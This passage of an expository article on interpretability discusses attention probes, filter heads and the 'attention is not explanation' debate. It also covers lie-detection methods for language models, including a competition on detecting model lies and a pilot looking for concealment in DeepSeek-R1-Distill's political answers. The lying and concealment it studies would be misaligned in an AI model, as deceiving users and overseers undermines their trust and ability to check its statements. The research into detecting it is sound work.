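A simpler probe, which used the average of the word vectors from before the model processed them in context, did nearly as well and was right 87 percent of the time. The word "aim" is a strong clue to ambition, regardless of the rest of the sentence. An ordinary text classifier could use the same clues, so it might well match the probes on these short texts, but Abdelwahab and colleagues did not test one.

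They argue that running a prompted judge for every concept would be too expensive, and that a judge has access only to the text, not to what the model is processing. But they used such a judge to produce their labels, after checking it against at least 360 human labels per concept and refining it until it was more than 90 percent accurate. A probe trained on these labels learns to imitate the judge at a lower cost, but it also learns some of the judge's mistakes.

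The training and test texts also came from the same generator, which the researchers acknowledge may inflate the results. As a further test, they wrote 50 stories per concept, each with 32 sentences, two of which contained the concept. Averaged over the stories, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 during those two sentences and fell below it elsewhere. Averaging word vectors no longer worked, because the other 30 sentences outweighed those two. This shows that the probe can follow a concept through a longer text, but an average over 50 stories doesn't show how often it is wrong about individual sentences.

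No one appears to have run filter heads on these texts. The datasets are public, so it would be fairly easy to test whether a question such as "Which sentences express ambition?" can replace several thousand labelled examples.

### Lie detectors on unfamiliar data

The broadest recent test of probes against a judge comes from a July 2026 competition that EleutherAI entered. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies told by three families of models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. A lie here meant a statement that contradicts what the model itself seems to believe, so the scores don't carry over to false sentences in someone else's text. None of the detectors EleutherAI describes reads the attention of individual heads, but the results show how the main rival methods behave when the data changes.

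Two EleutherAI researchers tried about 290 detectors on more than 30 datasets. Their best method used a judge model with 9 billion parameters, smaller than any of the models it was checking. The judge first answers the user's question without seeing the tested model's reply, then rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims. Finally, it classifies the reply as honest or deceptive twice, swapping the order of the two options to cancel any bias toward whichever comes first.

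The competition had two validation datasets, called Iris and Notus. The table gives the mean AUROC over the three families of models.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Organisers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| EleutherAI's judge | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI's judge with signals from inside the model | 0.987 | 0.903 |

A simple judge was almost perfect on Iris but close to chance on Notus, so a study that used only one of these datasets could have concluded either that simple judges work well or that they barely work. Better prompting accounted for most of the improvement on Notus. Reading the suspect model's internals added about 0.02 on each dataset.

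Much of that extra information came from something close to the model's own answer. The team showed the suspect model its conversation in a new context, asked whether the final reply had been honest, and compared the probabilities it gave "yes" and "no". They used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no claims to check.

The competition's organisers had a good reason to limit the probe. After the competition, they ran five linear probes on their full collection of test data, which had 6,168 examples covering 28 kinds of deception. Each probe did very well on some kinds but was reversed on at least one, giving honest replies higher deception scores than lies. On the Iris dataset, one of the organisers' probes reached an AUROC of 0.989 for the Qwen models but 0.479 for the Nemotron model.

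A reversed detector is worse than a useless one because a user who trusts it will check the wrong texts. Filter heads might avoid some reversals, since their queries come from a question about the text at hand rather than from a fixed training set. But for any given question, a head also scores every sentence along one direction, so researchers would still have to test for reversals.

The judge has a weakness too, because it relies heavily on its own knowledge. To show this, the team built 120 conversations in which the suspect model always replied that it didn't know the answer. The reply was false in half of them. Three judges told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, although the replies contained no clue. They seem to have assumed that the suspect model could answer whatever they could. This would work less well for a judge with much less knowledge than the model it is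 checking, and reading that model's internals might then be more useful.

The competition also shows that a detector can rank replies well but classify them less accurately at a fixed threshold. On Iris, the organisers' judge had an AUROC of 0.961, but its accuracy at a fixed threshold was only 82 percent, averaged equally over lies and honest replies.

### When the concept is rare

Many test sets contain a far higher proportion of positive cases than ordinary text does. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of false sentences and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. Its AUROC would typically be about 0.93 or higher, well above Lookback Lens's score on a new task. A user then runs it on articles in which 2 percent of the sentences are false.

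| | False sentences | True sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the articles | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |

Only 180 of the detector's 670 flags are correct, so its precision is about 27 percent. On a test set where half the sentences were false, its precision would be 95 percent. Its accuracy on the articles is also 95 percent, which is lower than the 98 percent a detector would get by never flagging anything.

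Catching every false sentence would raise the precision only to 29 percent, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger number of true sentences. For half the flags to be correct at 90 percent recall, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 1.8 percent of true sentences. For nine in ten to be correct, the limit would be about 0.2 percent.

False alarms also add up within an article. If the errors are independent, an article of 20 sentences, all true, has a 64 percent chance of having at least one flagged.

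Measuring error rates this low requires a lot of data. One of Kawasaki and Lee's benchmarks has 16 harmless cases, so a single false alarm amounts to a rate of 6 percent. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent would raise one false alarm per 500 true sentences on average, so even a rough estimate of that rate requires several thousand true sentences.

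## Does a head's attention show what the model has judged?

Suppose filter heads attend to the sentence about *The God Delusion*, and the model then answers that this sentence is false. The attention plot explains very little about how the model reached its answer if the model would have given the same answer with its attention elsewhere. Researchers have argued about this problem since 2019, mostly using networks older than the transformer.

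### The case against attention as an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with high attention weights should also be important by other measures, and moving the attention to different words should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions and pass information from word to word before a single attention layer combines the results.

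In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste" and scored the review 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Jain and Wallace found another set of attention weights that favoured "was" and produced essentially the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the score by only 0.006.

They also compared how words rank by attention with how they rank by gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if a word's input changed slightly. Average agreement between the two rankings, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. In a simpler network that does not pass information between words, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

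Jain and Wallace suspect that the problem arises because the network mixes information between words. Suppose "waste" contributes −6 to a review's score and every other word contributes 0. Moving all the attention from "waste" to "was" then changes the score from −6 to 0. But if the network first spreads the information so that every word contributes −5, the score is −5 whatever the attention weights are. Transformers also mix information between words, which is how a full stop can come to reflect a whole sentence, so they could have the same problem.

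The exception was when the network predicted, correctly or not, that a hospital patient had diabetes. Moving its attention then usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes are strong evidence of the disease. Attention may therefore be more informative when the evidence for a concept is concentrated in a few words.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the network's classification of a review or question changed. Zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the classification stayed the same, even in networks that typically attended to ten or fewer sentences.

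A network may have used an item even if removing it leaves the classification unchanged. If a question mentions sport in three sentences, for example, any one of them may be enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another until the classification changed. Attention was a poor guide to which items to remove in networks that mixed information between words. In every such network, removing items in order of their gradients took fewer removals than going in order of attention at least 1.6 times as often as it took more. In networks without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

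### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence that attention often differs from other measures of importance. They object to the experiments with alternative weights because a network learns its attention together with everything else, so weights that a researcher imposes separately for each text are not weights the network would produce. They also argue that an explanation need not be the only possible one. If two routes lead to the same prediction, knowing which one the network took is still informative.

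They then tested whether the networks needed attention by forcing some of them to weight every word equally. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so where a network attends hardly matters for that task. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter made a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's test by training new networks to make the same predictions as the originals while attending to different words. This worked on all four datasets they tried, although the new attention weights were usually less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. To test whether the new weights were as meaningful as the original networks' weights, they gave both to a simple network that processes each word separately.

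| Weights given to the simple network | F1 on long film reviews | F1 on one-sentence film reviews | F1 on diabetes notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 |
| From the ordinary network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 |
| From the network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 |

The ordinary weights helped on all three datasets, so they contain information about which words matter. On both sets of film reviews, the alternative weights were worse than no guidance. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, the two sets of learned weights did equally well, perhaps because they differed less. Wiegreffe and Pinter still concede that their results should worry anyone who treats attention as the only true explanation of a prediction.

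The question has no general answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the dispute rely mainly on experiments, and cites an argument that the answer depends heavily on the task. Some evidence for this comes from *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), which tried to train the same kind of alternative network for answering questions and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but did not get different attention on these tasks. This does not prove that no alternative exists, but it is mildly encouraging for filter heads, which also use a question to pick out part of a text.

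### How filter heads answer the objection

Sen Sharma and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace as a reason not to choose heads by their attention. The learned mask selected heads by their effect on the model's answer, so the finding that these heads attended to the matching item is not a result of how they were chosen.

Their intervention is also a more direct answer to Jain and Wallace. A head uses its query state only to set its attention weights, so replacing the query can affect the answer only by changing where the head attends. When the researchers replaced the filter heads' queries, the model usually chose a different object, so here different attention does lead to a different answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to imposed weights also applies less here, because the heads computed the new weights themselves, although they used a query from another prompt.

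This answer is convincing for lists of objects and of people with different professions. It is weaker for nationalities and landmarks, where moving the queries often failed to change the answer. The researchers did not repeat the experiment for false statements or reviews. For those they have only attention plots, the kind of evidence that Jain and Wallace warned about. The heads' causal role on lists makes the plots more credible, but the model could find false sentences through some other mechanism while these heads attend to them without affecting the answer.

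A researcher could run the missing test fairly simply, by moving the heads' queries from a prompt that asks which statements are false into one that asks which statements mention a book. If the model then picked a false statement that mentions no book, the heads' attention would have changed its answer. Ablating the heads would show whether the model can find false statements without them.

Even a successful test would not show where the model made the judgment. When the question comes before a list, the model may have flagged an item before the head attends to it, in which case the head is only retrieving an earlier judgment. The same could happen with a false sentence if the model routinely records that something is wrong with such sentences.

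### Can a probe learn something the model doesn't use?

Trained probes face a similar objection. Training can use any pattern that predicts the labels, so a probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading an answer the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They train the same kind of probe on random but consistent labels and measure how well it does.

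Suppose a dataset has many sentences about each of 100 people. A researcher tosses a coin for each person and labels all the sentences about that person "heads" or "tails". The model cannot have worked out these labels, so a probe can predict them for new sentences only by recognising the person and remembering the toss. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

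selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose the probe is right about truth 95 percent of the time. If it is also right about the coin tosses 90 percent of the time, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it may have learned which people tend to appear in false sentences. If its accuracy on the coin tosses is 55 percent, its selectivity is 40 points, and memorising people is a much less likely explanation.

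Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A linear probe was right 97.2 percent of the time on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated patterns, had almost the same accuracy on the real task (97.3 percent) but reached 92.8 percent on the control task. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy to 80.6 percent and hardly changed its accuracy on the real task.

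Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0 points). The first layer may have had higher accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to recognise. Someone choosing a head by its probe's accuracy could pick the wrong one for the same reason.

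*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best probe simply memorises words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a random model, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore better as a warning sign than as an exact measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still takes high selectivity as a sign that the model's vectors encode the property.

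A model can encode a property without using it. Most of the sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found, for example, separated positive from negative words well but had only a small effect on the model's answers. A control task would not have revealed this. Testing whether a model relies on what a probe detects requires an intervention.

Filter heads avoid part of this problem because nobody fits their weights to labels for the concept. But a researcher who tries 5,000 heads and keeps the one that best separates true from false sentences could still pick a head that responds to something other than truth.

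### Detecting the topic instead of the concept

If a head is responding to something other than the model's judgement, the most likely alternative is often the topic. If most of the false sentences in a dataset are about vaccines and most of the true ones are about football, a head that responds to medicine will seem to detect falsehood. A control task with random labels might not reveal this mistake, because the head need not have memorised anything.

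An experimenter ran into this problem in an August 2026 pilot while looking for signs that a model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was concealing something. The model answers some political questions in ways that seem to follow guidelines. The experimenter wrote 95 questions likely to produce such answers and paired each with a harmless one of the same form. For example, one question asked whether Taiwan is a sovereign, independent country, and its pair asked the same about Iceland. The experimenter took strong activity inside the model for a relevant word, such as "Taiwan", as a sign of concealment if the answer left out the statement that word belonged to.

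For proper nouns, this signal separated the two groups of questions with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with only 0.55 for all types of words together. But questions about China that had nothing to do with the guidelines produced 89 percent as much signal, so most of it evidently came from the subject of the question rather than from lying.

The experimenter then trained the model further on answers that followed the guidelines, expecting the signal to fall if the model came to believe what it was saying. The signal instead rose to 130 percent of its original level for the relevant words and to 115 percent for unrelated ones. This is hard to interpret because the training may have changed only what the model says. The experiment used one model and one broad topic, and did not look at attention heads. Still, every detector of this kind needs a check like the comparison with harmless questions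 about China.

Filter heads can be tested with true and false versions of the same sentence. If the heads attend to the false sentence "Carl Sagan won a Pulitzer Prize for *The God Delusion*" but not to the true version, which names *The Dragons of Eden*, the topic cannot be the reason. The test also needs passages on the same subject with no false sentences, because a detector that compares passages could otherwise respond to their topics.

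### Why one head is rarely the whole story

Ablating a head can make it look less important than it is, because other heads may compensate. Suppose head A normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and head B adds nothing unless A's contribution is missing, in which case it adds 2.5. Ablating A alone lowers the score by only 0.5, so A seems to provide a sixth of what it normally does. Ablating B alone changes nothing. Ablating both lowers the score by the full 3, which shows that the model needs one of them.

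Compensation also makes negative results hard to interpret, even when researchers ablate a group of heads. For example, Sen Sharma and colleagues' ablation barely affected presence detection, but the ablated heads may still contribute to it in the intact model.

A head may also contribute little because the important computation happens outside attention. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how models detect changes to their own internal vectors. The researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream of Google's Gemma-3-27B, then asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". The model detected 242 of the 500 concepts at least 32 percent of the time and the other 258 less often.

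For each of the 50 attention heads that seemed to contribute most, they trained two linear probes to predict which group a concept belonged to, one on the residual stream just before the head added its output and one just after. Adding the output changed the probes' accuracy by −0.1% ± 0.3% on average, and no single head improved it meaningfully.

These probes predicted which planted concepts the model would notice, not which concepts appeared in a text, so the result is not evidence that heads fail to detect false statements or complaints. The test was also demanding. The residual stream may already have contained most of the useful information, so a head could respond strongly to a planted concept without giving the probe any new information. A classifier that used only the planted vectors, before the model had processed them, could separate the concepts the model noticed from those it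 didn't with 75.6 percent accuracy (averaged equally over both groups).

Causal tests give better evidence of which parts of the model detect the concepts. Ablating any single attention layer had little effect on how often the model detected them. Replacing the output of the feed-forward network in layer 45 with its average from normal runs lowered the detection rate from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. The researchers conclude that the model relies either on attention heads that can replace one another or mainly on feed-forward networks. In either case, someone who observed only one head would miss most of what the model does.

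### Predicting and explaining

A detector only has to predict well on new data. A company that wants to find complaints in its reviews can use a head that doesn't affect the model's output, if the head also finds complaints in reviews that weren't used to choose it. Jain and Wallace tested whether attention explains a network's predictions, not whether it can locate a concept, so their objection doesn't rule out such a detector. Topic confounds do matter, because a detector that relies on the topic will fail when the topics change.

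To say that a model picked a sentence because certain heads attended to it, a researcher has to change that attention and show that the answer changes too. High accuracy in detecting the right sentence is not enough, because a head can attend to it every time without affecting what the model does.

A user needs this causal evidence when the claim is about the model and not just the text. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model recognised that a statement was false before repeating it to a customer. A developer may want to edit certain heads to stop the model from relying on false statements, which will not work if the model doesn't use those heads. Causal evidence can also help when there are few labelled examples from the setting where the detector will run, though it doesn't replace testing there. A head that the model depends on may be less likely to have done well only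 because of a quirk in the test data.

The auditor needs more than evidence that the heads affect the answer, because such heads might reflect what the model is going to say rather than what it has judged to be true. Many heads in later layers seemed to do this when Campbell and colleagues told Llama-2-70B to lie. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to test the heads both when the model answers honestly and when it is told to lie.
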